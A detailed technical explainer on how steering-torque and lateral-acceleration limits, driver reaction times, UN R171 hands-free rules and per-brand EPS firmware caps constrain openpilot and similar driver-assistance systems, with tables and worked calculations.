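The table covers the gradual case, in which acceleration builds at 5 m/s³ to 3 m/s² on a straight road. It assumes that the car accelerates back at 3 m/s² as soon as the driver's correction takes effect. The car could move further sideways than the table shows because a real correction also takes time to build up, or less far because most cars can turn harder than that on a dry road.

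| Correction takes effect after | Distance moved by then | Sideways speed by then | Farthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.1 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m |
| 0.9 s | 0.6 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.1 m |
| 1.1 s | 1.0 m | 2.4 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 1.4 s | 1.9 m | 3.3 m/s | 3.7 m |
| 2.0 s | 4.4 m | 5.1 m/s | 8.7 m |

The driver's correction has to take effect within about 0.83 seconds to keep the car from moving more than 0.9 meters sideways. If it takes half a second longer, the car ends up most of a lane away. A steering limit set at the full 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration therefore mainly protects drivers who respond quickly.

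Drivers with their hands on the wheel have the best chance of correcting the steering in time. They feel the torque build before the car visibly moves, and can plausibly correct it within about half a second. Even before they react, their arms resist the torque, so the wheel turns less than it would if no one were holding it.

A hands-free driver has to see or feel the car moving, reach for the wheel and then turn it. Regulation 171 offers an indirect benchmark for how long such a reaction takes. When the system changes lanes, it must not force a driver approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². The calculation allows that driver 1.4 seconds before braking starts, or 0.4 seconds if the lane-changing car has already been moving sideways for a second with the approaching vehicle in its sensors' view. Braking for another car is a different task from taking hold of the steering wheel,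 but if a hands-free driver took the same 1.4 seconds, the car would end up 3.7 meters from its path, which is a full lane width.

Distracted drivers have to look up before they can correct the steering. Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, their eyes can be off the road for 5 seconds before the system has to warn them. A stronger warning must follow within another 3 seconds, and an instruction to take over within 5 seconds after that. A steering error at the full limit would be over before the first of these warnings.

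openpilot's other main safety requirement, besides the limit on sudden changes of path, is that the driver can always retake control at once by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. Either action stops the wrong requests, but the car keeps the direction it has. After 1.1 seconds of full error, it is moving sideways at 2.4 m/s and will cross the next lane in about a second and a half unless someone steers back.

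In *After Vehicle Automation Fails*, DinparastDjadid studied what happened when automation suddenly stopped steering while drivers worked on a task that kept their eyes off the road. How far they strayed from the lane depended strongly on the direction the car was pointing and how far the steering wheel was turned at that moment. A simple model of how people steer by sight reproduced the cars' paths but not the drivers' steering wheel movements.

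### Simulated failures with real drivers

*Level 2 hands-off* (2023) reports some of the largest recent experiments. The VDA, the German car industry's association, commissioned the work from fka, an engineering company in Aachen. With two university institutes and its American subsidiary, fka ran four driving-simulator studies, a field test around Munich and a survey of experienced users. The project compared hands-on systems, which check that the driver is holding the wheel, with hands-free systems, which check where the driver is looking.

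The scenario most like a wrong steering request was a failure that made the car drift out of its lane. The other two scenarios tested limits of the system. One involved roadworks or the end of a lane, and the other involved a "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane.

| Simulated event | Crashes, hands-on system | Crashes, hands-free system |
|---|---|---|
| Lane drift | 0 of 77 | 1 of 74 |
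| Roadworks or end of lane | 5 of 116 | 2 of 133 |
| Cut-out | 1 of 60 | 5 of 97 |
| All three | 6 of 253 | 8 of 304 |

Across all the events, drivers crashed in 2.4 percent of those with hands-on systems and 2.6 percent of those with hands-free ones. fka sorted the results into the controllability classes of ISO 26262. An event is "simply controllable" if at least 99 percent of drivers can avoid harm and "normally controllable" if at least 90 percent can. Lane drift with hands-on systems was simply controllable, and every other combination of event and system was normally controllable.

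The difference between those two labels rests on one crash, which could easily be chance. There were also too few trials to support the stricter label. With no crashes in 77 independent trials, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that 99 percent of drivers can cope requires about 300 trials without a crash. For the hands-free group, which had one crash in 74 trials, the upper bound is about 6 percent. Some people also met more than one drift, and a driver who has just experienced one is ready for the next. Counting only first drifts, the hands-free group had one crash in 37 trials.

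The criterion for lane drift was also lenient, because fka counted a crash only if the car touched the barrier. A driver who crossed the line and came back counted as successful, even though a real road might have had a truck in the next lane. The results show that most drivers eventually regain control, but not how many do so within the 0.9 meters that a lane offers.

In one of the simulator studies, the car braked by itself if the driver had not intervened within five seconds of the roadworks becoming visible. Four of 19 drivers with a hands-on system and two of 19 with a hands-free one never overruled that braking. This suggests that having to hold the wheel doesn't guarantee a prompt response. It doesn't measure reaction time to a steering fault, though, because the roadworks were in plain view and nothing pulled at the wheel to alert the drivers.

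### Torque and the controllability classes

ISO 26262 defines its controllability classes, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), by the share of drivers who can cope with a failure. A steering engineer cannot program that share into an EPS. In *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System*, Salih and Olawoyin (2020) argued that the standard's definition of controllability "is not fully mature" and proposed linking each class to a range of torques. An engineer could then measure the torque in a given failure and look up the class.

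The ranges come from tests of human strength. For his dissertation, *Intelligent Performance, Architecture Analysis, Functional Safety Metrics of Automated Steering Systems*, Salih (2022) measured hand-grip strength and steering-wheel torque and based the classes on "human torque capability". He was mainly concerned with a sudden loss of power assistance. Cars are getting heavier and the forces at the steering rack are growing, so a driver whose assistance fails has to steer with more effort. He concluded that the rating for this hazard should rise from ASIL B, which the Volpe analysis also gives, to ASIL C.

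A strength scale suits loss of assistance well, because the driver knows where to steer but may be unable to turn the wheel far enough. It suits a wrong steering request less well, because the driver can often overcome the torque but may not do so in time. Almost anyone can overcome a pull of 2 N·m, but if nobody is holding the wheel, the car may leave its lane before the driver can take hold of it. The 50-newton rule also doesn't account for this delay.

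Later in the dissertation, Salih redefined the classes for highly automated cars by the car's position relative to the lane markings, and added a marker for a wheel approaching the line. Position is closer to what matters for lane centering because it reflects both the size of an error and how long it lasted. The EPS can enforce a torque ceiling by itself, but it has no camera, so it would need data from another unit to enforce a limit on lane position.

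### Hands-free driving

ISO wrote its figures for drivers who are already steering. The 2014 edition of ISO 11270 classes a system that drives while the driver is out of the control loop, for example "without a hand on the steering wheel", as automatic driving, which it excludes from lane keeping. A revision is under way, and ISO's project page, *Intelligent transport systems*, describes lane keeping as support for manual driving and excludes systems that reduce the work of steering through sustained control. openpilot takes its 0.9 seconds from this standard, although it provides that kind of sustained control.

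A lower limit would make steering errors easier to correct, but it would also restrict the bends the system can follow. Suppose hands-free drivers need 1.4 seconds and the car must stay within 0.9 meters of its path. Using the same assumed recovery of 3 m/s² and ignoring the build-up, the highest permissible lateral acceleration is about 0.7 m/s². At 30 meters per second on a level road, a car with that limit cannot follow a bend with a radius under about 1,200 meters. Many highway bends are tighter, and the firmware cannot make an exception for them because it has no information about the road's path.

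Regulators have instead kept hands-free driving usable and relied on cameras that watch the driver. The 2024 text of Regulation 171 still required a warning when the driver's hands were off the wheel, and it left paragraphs blank for hands-free rules. A first set of amendments filled them in. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the amendments let a system start maneuvers by itself and skip the requests to hold the wheel. No country objected within six months, and the amendments became binding on September 26, 2025 (United Nations, 2025). An April 2026 proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covers hands-free use on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

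The defense of this approach rests largely on fka's work for the car industry. Drivers using hands-free systems watched the road at least as much as drivers using hands-on systems, and they intervened no later when the system reached its limits. fka's explanation is that people decide what to do while moving their hands to the wheel, so the reach adds little delay. Drivers using hands-free systems were also no more likely to take up other activities. Some users of hands-on systems took their hands off the wheel anyway, without a camera to monitor their eyes.

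In that comparison, the hands-free cars had gaze monitoring and the hands-on cars had hand detection, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of having hands on the wheel. fka credits the good hands-free results to the monitoring. The findings support watching the driver's eyes, but they don't show that taking hands off the wheel is harmless. A system that checked both eyes and hands might do better than one that checked only one of them. In a separate simulator study, fka found no difference in how critical situations became between monitoring that tolerated 3 seconds of inattention and monitoring that tolerated 5.

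fka acknowledges that earlier research points the other way. Several studies it cites found that drivers regained control less well after hands-free driving. In one line of work, 28 percent of drivers crashed with their eyes on the object they hit, even after explanations of the system's limits and reminders to pay attention. They saw the problem and apparently expected the car to deal with it. fka found no clear sign of this among its own participants, but it could not study how people behave after months of use, when trust has had time to grow.

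*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argues that looking at the road does not prove readiness to act. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes cannot establish whether the driver is thinking about something else. The group adds that people supervise systems less attentively as the systems improve, yet the rules expect them to intervene "in a split second". In a letter opposing an exemption for hands-off driving, ETSC also noted that an industry road study, apparently fka's, had a safety co-driver in the car. The co-driver's presence would deter most people from picking up their phones.

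The critics' argument is stronger for sudden steering errors than it appears from fka's overall crash figures. Roadworks come into view several seconds ahead, so an attentive driver can prepare with hands still in the lap, but a wrong steering request comes without warning. fka's only direct evidence on such errors is the lane-drift scenario, which had one crash and used a lenient criterion. However, researchers who simulated sudden steering errors in special test cars, with trained safety drivers, found that attentive drivers could control the resulting lane drifts hands-free. The table of late corrections also assumes an error at the full legal limit. If a particular car's steering firmware allows much less, a hands-free driver has more time, although a weak error that lasts can still take the car out of its lane.

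Regulators have adopted new amendments without settling the question. At a UN working session in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier amendments before adding new ones, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The drafting group's chair replied that each new series of amendments added uses and was not meant to fix safety defects in the last one. The session chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. Norway expressed reservations about the wider scope for hands-free driving, and the session sent the second set of amendments to a vote. The responsible UN committee adopted them in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

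## The limits found on production cars

The time a driver has to correct a steering error depends on the car, because each manufacturer sets its own limit. Manufacturers rarely publish these limits, so most of what outsiders know comes from openpilot's source code and from owners who have recorded the messages in their own cars. A recording of the stock system shows the largest torque that the carmaker's software requested on that drive. The EPS must accept at least that much, but it may accept more. A limit in openpilot's code shows only what comma.ai chose to send, which may be more or less than the steering firmware would carry out.

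The code values in the table date from 2024. By February 2025, comma.ai had moved its car-specific safety code from the panda repository to opendbc, and some values may have changed since. The "units" are the numbers in each brand's steering message, so 1,000 units in a Subaru can't be compared with 1,000 in a Toyota.

| Brand | What is known about the limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | The EPS holds torque to "a very small amount" | Early openpilot document |
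| Toyota | The EPS ignores requests beyond ±1,500 units | Early openpilot document |
| GM | 3 N·m, enforced by an unnamed part of the car | Comment in 2024 code |
| Ford | The EPS interrupts lane keeping after 10 seconds | Older openpilot wiki page |
| Hyundai, Kia, Genesis | EPS ceiling unknown; openpilot stops at 255, 270 or 384 units | 2024 code |
| Subaru Legacy and Outback, 2020–22 | EPS ceiling apparently above 1,400 units; openpilot stopped at 1,000 | 2024 proposal by a contributor |

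### Honda, Toyota and GM

According to an early openpilot safety document, which covers only Honda and Toyota, Honda's EPS allows so little torque that no message can make it jerk the wheel. The developers cited this limit for steering torque, but they had to set their own for braking. Honda's brake message allowed full braking, so they capped it at a quarter of the maximum (about 0.3 g) in both the main software and the safety firmware.

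The claim includes no number or test result, and it describes the Hondas of its time. comma.ai's current *Safety* page does not discuss any brand's EPS and refers readers to the code for each vehicle. openpilot's *Honda Acura*, a wiki page last edited in December 2025, still describes the available steering torque as generally low, but improved in some recent model years. If the newer cars accept more torque, the old claim may not apply to them.

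According to the early document, Toyota's EPS does not respond to requests outside ±1,500 units. If that wording is exact, the firmware rejects an excessive request instead of reducing it to the limit, so a request for 1,600 units would produce no steering. openpilot also capped its own requests at 1,500 units, and still did in 2024, so in normal use it never exceeds the EPS's limit.

Toyota's steering units also react to sudden changes in the requested torque. According to a comment in the 2024 code, a RAV4 reports a fault if the request falls by 45 units or more between consecutive messages, while a Prius seemed to tolerate drops of 50. At 100 messages a second, drops of 45 units would take the requested torque from its maximum to zero in a third of a second. The firmware may treat such a fast drop as a sign that the sender has failed.

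The same unit can represent different amounts of torque in different cars, even within one brand. openpilot's 2024 code interpreted the torque that a Toyota EPS reports using a scale factor of 73 for most models, but 66 for the Prius, 88 for the 2017–19 Corolla and 100 for the Lexus CT.

GM is the only brand here with a public figure in physical units. A comment in the 2024 code reads "GM limit is 3Nm", next to a maximum of 300 units, so one unit is probably 0.01 N·m. From the comment alone, the limit could be a ceiling in the EPS or the largest request that GM's own lane-keeping software makes. If the 3 N·m acts at the steering wheel, a driver can resist it with about 16 newtons at the rim of a 38-centimeter wheel, roughly a third of the force that the UN rules allow.

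GM's EPS firmware probably runs a feedback loop of its own as well as clipping requests. In openpilot 0.9.2, comma.ai reduced a steering lag in GM cars that it attributed to torque windup inside the EPS. Windup would not occur in a unit that only compared each request with a ceiling.

### Ford's path requests

Ford's lane-centering interface takes neither a torque nor a wheel angle. The sending software describes the center of the lane ahead, 20 times a second, as a curve with four coefficients. With consistent signs, the curve is

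y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + ½c₂x² + ⅙c₃x³

where x is the distance ahead and y is the sideways position of the lane center. The first coefficient is the car's offset from the center and the second is the angle between the car and the lane. The third is the lane's curvature, and the fourth is how quickly the curvature changes along the road.

The EPS works out the steering itself from this description and other measurements, including the car's speed and yaw rate (how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis). The sender therefore cannot easily control the steering angle, according to a comment in openpilot's 2024 code.

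This design also obscures the upper limit on steering requests. The curvature field in the message can hold values up to about 0.02 per meter, a turn with a 50-meter radius. At 30 meters per second (67 mph), that turn would require a lateral acceleration of 18 m/s², far beyond the grip of ordinary tires. The message format therefore provides no protection at highway speed, and any protection on the car's side has to come from a limit inside the firmware. openpilot's code contains no figure for such a limit.

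The message also sets how closely the EPS should follow the path. According to a comment in the code, Ford's stock system always selects "comfortable". openpilot selected "precise", so it could stay within every numerical limit and still run the EPS in a mode that Ford's own software doesn't use.

Ford's older lane-keeping function, which nudges a drifting car back into its lane, has an unusual time limit. According to *Ford*, an older page on openpilot's wiki, the steering firmware locks the function out for about 200 to 300 milliseconds after 10 seconds of operation. A time limit helps against a weak error that lasts, which a torque ceiling doesn't stop. But 10 seconds is far too long to help with a sudden error, which can move a car a meter sideways in about one second. The lockout mainly stops software from using lane keeping for continuous lane centering. During each lockout, a car at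 highway speed travels 6 to 9 meters without steering from the software, possibly in the middle of a bend. openpilot uses the lane-centering interface instead, which has no lockout.

Ford's cars also restrict some functions by speed. The parking function can steer only up to 5 mph. Lane keeping has a minimum speed, which the wiki page gives as 10 mph for the F-150 and 35 mph for the fourth-generation Focus, while lane centering works at any speed. Depending on the model, openpilot cannot steer a Honda below 3, 15 or 43 mph. In the 2024 code, the minimum was 32 mph for the 2017–19 Hyundai Elantra and 37 mph for the 2015–16 Hyundai Genesis. openpilot steers other cars from a standstill, so these minimums probably come from the cars rather than from openpilot. They don't protect against errors on the highway, where a driver has the least room to correct them.

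### Cars that accept more than their stock systems use

For Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars with torque control, openpilot's developers set the maximum torque request themselves. According to a comment in the 2024 code, the maximum should be the largest value that the stock lane-keeping system requests. It was usually 384 units, but the developers lowered it to 255 for 13 groups of models whose stock systems never requested as much as 384, including the Kia Forte and the Genesis G80.

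Hyundai has presumably checked that ordinary drivers can cope with the torque its own system uses, so an add-on that stays below that level benefits somewhat from this testing. If nobody recorded the stock system's strongest request, openpilot's cap will be lower than it needs to be, which errs on the safe side.

Software that stays within a stock system's maximum can still steer differently from that system. The stock system may reach 384 units briefly in a sharp bend, after its software has checked that the lane markings are clear. A neural network could mistakenly hold 384 units on a straight road, and Hyundai's tests of brief peaks in bends would reveal little about that case.

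Another group of Hyundai and Kia cars produced significantly more torque than most, according to the code, and the developers limited them to 270 units, or 70 percent of the usual maximum. That restriction makes sense only if the EPS in these cars would carry out a larger request, so the lower limit is in the add-on. The panda code had a setting for the same limits, so the safety firmware could enforce them even if the main software failed.

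Newer cars from the group may leave even more to the software that sends the steering requests. *HKG* (sunnyhaibin, 2025) proposed openpilot support for the 2025–26 Genesis GV80, which uses angle control. In March 2026, another developer commented that the software had to match the stock system's "torque reduction gain" closely. The name suggests a factor, sent with the requested angle, that reduces the torque the EPS may use to reach that angle. The proposed code includes a rate at which this factor drops when the driver overrides the system. If that reading is right, how easily a driver can take back the steering depends partly on the add-on's software.

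The best-documented disagreement over where a cap should be concerns the 2020–22 Subaru Legacy and Outback, which Subaru enthusiasts call "Global Gen 2". According to openpilot's wiki page *Subaru*, these cars use torque control, while models from 2023 on use angle control.

In 2022, openpilot's cap for the Gen 2 cars was 2,047 units. The developers decided this was too high and cut it to 1,100, then to 1,000. A contributor objected in *Subaru*, a 2024 proposal to change openpilot's code. He had tested the stock system, EyeSight, on a 2020 Outback and found that it used up to 1,400 units. He wrote that at 1,000 the cars could not handle "basic highway curves". He considered 1,400 much better but still too low for some highway bends, so he proposed 1,600. He reported that in a few thousand miles of highway and city driving with that cap, no maneuver had felt too aggressive to correct. The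 project closed his proposal, as it had an earlier one for 1,400.

| Cap | Share of the stock system's 1,400 units |
|---|---|
| 2,047 (2022) | 146% |
| 1,600 (proposed in 2024) | 114% |
| 1,100 (first reduction) | 79% |
| 1,000 (second reduction) | 71% |

The contributor had good reasons to object to openpilot's cap of 1,000 units. It was well below the torque that Subaru itself used, so drivers had to intervene often. The cap would have been 1,400 units under the rule for Hyundai.

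His evidence for 1,600 was weaker. Several thousand miles of ordinary driving mainly test what happens when the network steers correctly. The cap exists for moments when the network wrongly requests full torque, and those miles include few of them, perhaps none. He was also an attentive driver who knew he was testing a stronger setting. A better test would trigger full-torque errors on a closed track and measure how far the car moves before various drivers correct it.

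If the contributor's Subaru followed bends at 1,600 units that it could not follow at 1,400, the EPS was applying more torque than the stock system requests. The firmware's limit in these cars must then be above 1,400 units, and in practice it was openpilot's cap that limited the torque.

Subaru's EPS may also restrict how fast the steering wheel turns. openpilot's 2024 code for Subaru includes a limit of 25 degrees per second, with a comment that "the real limit" probably involves the total change in angle over a longer time. The value is apparently an estimate of how fast the wheel can turn before the EPS reports a fault. In a Subaru XV, which has a steering ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.67 meters, turning the wheel at 25 degrees per second would produce a lateral jerk of nearly 10 m/s³ at 30 meters per second, about twice the limit in the ISO standard and the UN rules. At half that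 speed, the jerk would be about 2.5 m/s³, well below the limit.

### Why the same torque turns two cars differently

When a car turns, the road pushes its front tires sideways. The force acts slightly behind the axis around which each wheel steers, so it tends to straighten the wheels, and the steering has to supply torque to hold them in the turn. In a simplified model without friction or additional power assistance, the torque needed at the steering wheel is

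T = m · a · t / i

where m is the mass resting on the front wheels, a is the lateral acceleration, t is the distance between the force and the steering axis, and i is the steering ratio.

The same torque limit could allow much more lateral acceleration in one car than in another, as an example with invented values shows. Two cars each have a steering ratio of 15 and a torque of 3 N·m. The first carries 900 kilograms on its front wheels, and the lateral force acts 30 millimeters behind the steering axis, so its lateral acceleration is 3 × 15 ÷ (900 × 0.03) = 1.7 m/s². The second carries 1,100 kilograms, and the distance is 50 millimeters, so it reaches only 0.8 m/s².

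Speed doesn't appear in the formula. A bend with a 125-meter radius at 15 meters per second and a 500-meter bend at 30 meters per second both need 1.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so they need the same torque. comma.ai found roughly this pattern in data from its users' cars and built a steering controller on it. The pattern is convenient for a safety limit because a fixed torque ceiling, unlike a fixed ceiling on steering angle, approximately limits lateral acceleration across a range of speeds, and lateral acceleration is the quantity that the ISO and UN figures restrict.

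comma.ai published data for checking this relationship car by car. *commaSteeringControl* (2023) contains about 12,500 hours of driving with openpilot engaged, in hundreds of models from more than 10 brands. Each recording includes the torque request on a scale from −1 to 1, the car's speed, the sideways slope of the road, the lateral acceleration and the version of the EPS firmware. openpilot's simplest model fits a straight line to such data:

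lateral acceleration, corrected for road slope ≈ F · u

where u is the torque request and F is a constant for the car. At full request, u equals 1, so F is approximately the strongest turn that openpilot can produce. The software also estimates friction in the steering, which uses up some of the torque.

The straight line fits some cars poorly. comma.ai describes GM's cars as notoriously nonlinear. In the formula it used for the Chevrolet Bolt, the torque needed rises steeply in gentle turns and more slowly in sharper ones. A line fitted only to a Bolt's gentle turns would underestimate how sharply the car turns at full torque.

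The notes to *commaSteeringControl* explain that the EPS in many cars processes and smooths the steering request, so the response depends on earlier requests as well as the current one. In a few models, cars with different EPS firmware versions steer "dramatically" differently. A limit measured on one car may therefore not apply to another of the same model and year.

### How tight a bend each car can hold

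opendbc-site, a website about cars that openpilot supports, lists maximum lateral accelerations for individual models. In *CSV Download*, a January 2026 opendbc-site discussion, the site's author said that he had extracted the data from comma.ai's opendbc, but he did not explain how the maxima were measured. They describe the car and openpilot together, so each one reflects the lower of openpilot's limit and the EPS's.

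The number in the steering message is a poor guide to how hard a car can turn, as three Hyundais show. openpilot's 2024 code allowed 384 units for the Veloster, and opendbc-site's *Hyundai Veloster 2019-20* lists a maximum lateral acceleration of 1.30 m/s². The code allowed only 255 units for two other models, but their listed maximums are higher, at 1.58 m/s² in opendbc-site's *Hyundai Santa Fe Plug-in Hybrid 2022-23* and 1.61 m/s² in opendbc-site's *Hyundai Ioniq Electric 2019*. The Santa Fe is over a third heavier than the Veloster, so weight cannot explain the difference. One unit probably produces more torque in the Santa Fe, or its steering needs less torque for the same turn.

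The range is much wider across brands. Among eight examples, the lowest maximum is 0.27 m/s², in opendbc-site's *Honda CR-V 2017-22*, and the highest is 2.50 m/s², in its *Hyundai Kona Electric (with HDA II, Korea only) 2023*. The maximums in its *Honda Civic 2019-21*, *Subaru XV 2018-19* and *Toyota RAV4 2022* fall between these two.

The tightest bend a car can hold on a level road has a radius of R = v² ÷ a, where v is the car's speed and a is its maximum lateral acceleration. At 30 meters per second, the RAV4's 1.93 m/s² gives 900 ÷ 1.93 = 466 meters. The Civic's 0.40 m/s² gives 900 ÷ 0.40 = 2,250 meters, nearly five times as large. A low maximum has the benefit that a steering error moves the car off course more slowly. The last column of the table gives the time a full-strength error takes to move the car 1 meter off a straight path, assuming the car reaches the maximum acceleration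 instantly.

| Car | Maximum lateral acceleration | Tightest bend at 30 m/s | Time for an error to move the car 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V 2017–22 | 0.27 m/s² | 3,330 m | 2.7 s |
| Honda Civic 2019–21 | 0.40 m/s² | 2,250 m | 2.2 s |
| Subaru XV 2018–19 | 0.82 m/s² | 1,100 m | 1.6 s |
| Hyundai Veloster 2019–20 | 1.30 m/s² | 690 m | 1.2 s |
| Hyundai Santa Fe Plug-in Hybrid 2022–23 | 1.58 m/s² | 570 m | 1.1 s |
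| Hyundai Ioniq Electric 2019 | 1.61 m/s² | 560 m | 1.1 s |
| Toyota RAV4 2022 | 1.93 m/s² | 470 m | 1.0 s |
| Hyundai Kona Electric 2023 (Korea) | 2.50 m/s² | 360 m | 0.9 s |

The two Honda figures are so low that they may understate what the cars can do. A Civic that could manage only 0.40 m/s² would run wide in many ordinary highway bends at 67 mph. In a bend banked at 4 percent, gravity would supply almost another 0.4 m/s², reducing the tightest radius the car could follow at that speed to about 1,100 meters. The ranking is more believable than the exact values because it agrees with the users' wiki. According to openpilot's *Honda Acura*, Hondas are best suited to highways and generally straight roads, and may have to slow down for sharper turns.

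If the Civic enters a level bend with a 1,000-meter radius at 30 meters per second, it needs 0.9 m/s² of lateral acceleration to follow the bend but can supply only 0.4. It therefore accelerates outward at 0.5 m/s² relative to the lane. In 1.9 seconds it moves 0.9 meters, enough to reach the line in a typical lane. It would have to slow to 20 meters per second (45 mph) to hold the bend without the driver's help. The RAV4 would take the same bend with less than half its available steering.

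openpilot warns the driver when steering stays at its limit for a set time, which opendbc-site lists as 0.8 seconds for the Civic and 0.4 seconds for the RAV4. In this example, the Civic's driver would have about 1.1 seconds between the warning and the line. An attentive driver should manage that easily, since the bend is visible in advance and the wheel only needs to turn a little further. A distracted one might not.

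A higher limit becomes a disadvantage when the software steers wrongly. If the hands-free driver's correction takes effect after 1.4 seconds and the car then accelerates sideways toward its original path at 3 m/s², a steering error at the firmware's limit would carry the Civic about 0.4 meters off that path, and it would stay in its lane. The XV would move about 1 meter and just cross the line. The RAV4 would move about 3.1 meters, most of the way into the next lane, even though its maximum lateral acceleration is two-thirds of the 3 m/s² that ISO 11270 permits.

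## The checks left to an add-on system

The same openpilot software steers a Honda Civic and a Toyota RAV4, but a full-strength steering error would move the RAV4 a meter off its path in less than half the time it would take in the Civic. Honda's steering firmware limits such errors enough that openpilot has to do little about them. The software needs its own rules on the RAV4, and more rules on cars that accept a steering angle.

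### Three principles

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai blog post for people who modify the software, sets out three principles:

1. The driver is always paying attention.
2. The driver can always take back manual control immediately.
3. The car never changes its path too fast for the driver to react safely.

Driver monitoring checks whether the driver is paying attention. At the time of the post, openpilot used both a driver-facing camera and a check for hands on the wheel, and comma.ai accepted modified versions that kept only one of them.

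The panda, the board between openpilot's main computer and the car, ensures that the driver can take over. A torque limit in the EPS can't replace this check, because the EPS carries out well-formed requests and may be unable to detect that the driver has just braked to disengage openpilot.

The limit on sudden changes of path is where the steering firmware can save the add-on work. comma.ai writes that using the carmaker's own driver-assistance messages as designed gives "a lot of protection". In 2018, the company turned the principles into requirements that a programmer could test. Three of them concern steering:

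- After a completely wrong steering request, the driver has at least 1 second before the car strays significantly from its path.
- After a sudden loss of steering torque in a bend, the driver also has at least 1 second.
- The driver can correct openpilot's steering with less than 3 N·m of extra torque at the wheel.

The last figure is about a third of what the UN rules allow. The amount of code needed to meet these targets depends on what the car's own firmware already does.

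### The switch that only the driver can turn on

The panda keeps a variable called controls_allowed. While it is false, openpilot cannot steer. It becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake must also make it false immediately. Toyotas provide some redundancy because the car cancels its own cruise control when the driver brakes, and the panda reads both the cruise state and the brake pedal.

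A fault in the main computer should not be able to turn this switch on. *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, a set of tests from 2024, contains the rule for Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars whose stock cruise control still manages the speed. The panda allows control only if cruise control comes on and one of the last eight button messages contains a suitable press by the driver. openpilot can imitate the "resume" button while control is already allowed and the "cancel" button while cruise control is on. The panda blocks it from imitating the "set" button, which could otherwise start cruise control without anyone asking for it.

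In openpilot's early safety document, pressing either the brake or the accelerator ended control. The current *Safety* page lists only the brake pedal and the cancel button as ways to disengage openpilot, though drivers can choose in the settings whether the accelerator does too. Turning the steering wheel isn't on the list, so if a driver swerves around something without braking, openpilot stays engaged and the driver depends on the torque and angle limits.

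### Honda: no number for steering

openpilot's developers originally left the cap on steering torque to Honda's EPS. As of 2024, the steering check in the Honda safety code was still a single condition: while control is off, block any request for torque other than zero. While control is on, the panda lets through any torque value the message can hold.

A faulty program could therefore jump from requesting no torque to requesting the maximum in one message. Honda's firmware alone would have to cap the torque, build it up gradually and yield to the driver. The advantage is that the add-on's developers don't have to choose a torque limit for each model or interpret a torque sensor, and a reviewer can check the one condition very quickly.

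This works as long as the EPS in each new Honda is as restrictive as those in older models. *Honda* (mvl-boston, 2025) proposed support for the 2023–25 Accord. Its description included "Limited torque as typical for Honda models" but no measurement. The proposal at first included changes to the safety code by two other developers. The project's labeling tool removed the proposal's "car safety" label on the day of the merge, which suggests that the final version added the Accord without changing that code.

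A full error takes 2.2 seconds to move the Civic 1 meter, well over comma.ai's target of 1 second. A Honda that could turn as hard as the RAV4 would take about 1.0 second unless its EPS also built up torque gradually. Without that buildup, the single condition would not be enough, and someone would have to test the car to find the problem because it would not be visible in the code.

### Toyota: maximum, ramp and gap

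On Toyotas with torque control, openpilot applies three limits, in both its main software and the panda:

- The request stays within 1,500 units in either direction.
- It rises only gradually.
- It stays within 350 units of the torque that the EPS motor is producing.

The maximum matches the one in Toyota's EPS, but the ramp is openpilot's own. In the 2024 code, the request can grow by 15 units per message, with a message every 10 milliseconds, so reaching the maximum of 1,500 units takes 1,500 ÷ 15 × 0.01 = 1.0 second.

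| Cars (2024 code) | Maximum | Largest rise per message | Time from zero to maximum | Largest fall per message | Time from maximum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, newer controller | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0 s | 25 | 0.6 s |
| Toyota, older controller | 1,500 | 10 | 1.5 s | 25 | 0.6 s |
| Most Hyundai, Kia and Genesis | 384 | 3 | 1.28 s | 7 | 0.55 s |
| Those with weaker stock requests | 255 | 3 | 0.85 s | 7 | 0.37 s |
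| Those with unusually strong steering | 270 | 2 | 1.35 s | 3 | 0.9 s |

The early document required the torque ramp to last at least 1.5 seconds on every Toyota. The RAV4's listed maximum lateral acceleration of 1.93 m/s² allows a rough estimate of the effect of shortening the ramp to 1.0 second. If lateral acceleration rises in proportion to torque, an erroneous request for full torque would move the car 1 meter in 1.67 seconds with the old ramp, 1.48 seconds with the new one, and 1.02 seconds with no ramp. The change therefore gives the driver about 0.2 seconds less to react, but the new ramp still provides almost half a second more than a torque ceiling alone would.

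The gap rule limits the steering request when the EPS isn't responding to it. Without the rule, if the EPS stopped responding to openpilot for a few seconds, the request could climb to 1,500 units, and the motor might suddenly deliver all of it when the EPS started responding again. The rule holds the request at 350 units (23 percent of the maximum, or about 0.45 m/s² in the RAV4) until the motor begins to follow. In normal driving the rule rarely matters, because at 15 units per message the request takes 0.23 seconds to get 350 units ahead of the motor.

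When a steering request exceeds the limits, the main software reduces it to the limit and sends it, whereas the panda blocks the whole message, so the EPS receives nothing from openpilot in that cycle. Blocking a message during correct steering would itself be a fault, so on some cars the developers set the panda's limits slightly looser than the main software's. The panda should therefore act only when the main software has failed to obey its own limits.

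### When the driver pushes back

On Hyundais with torque control, openpilot lowers its maximum as the driver resists. The rule is

L = M + k · (A − d), kept between 0 and M

where L is the torque that openpilot may request, M is the normal maximum, and d is the driver's torque against the request. A is an allowance, the resistance that openpilot ignores, and k sets how steeply the limit falls after that. In the 2024 code for most Hyundais, M is 384, A is 50 and k is 2.

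| Driver's torque against openpilot | Calculation | openpilot's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 384 + 2 × (50 − 50) | 384 |
| 150 units | 384 + 2 × (50 − 150) | 184 |
| 242 units | 384 + 2 × (50 − 242) | 0 |

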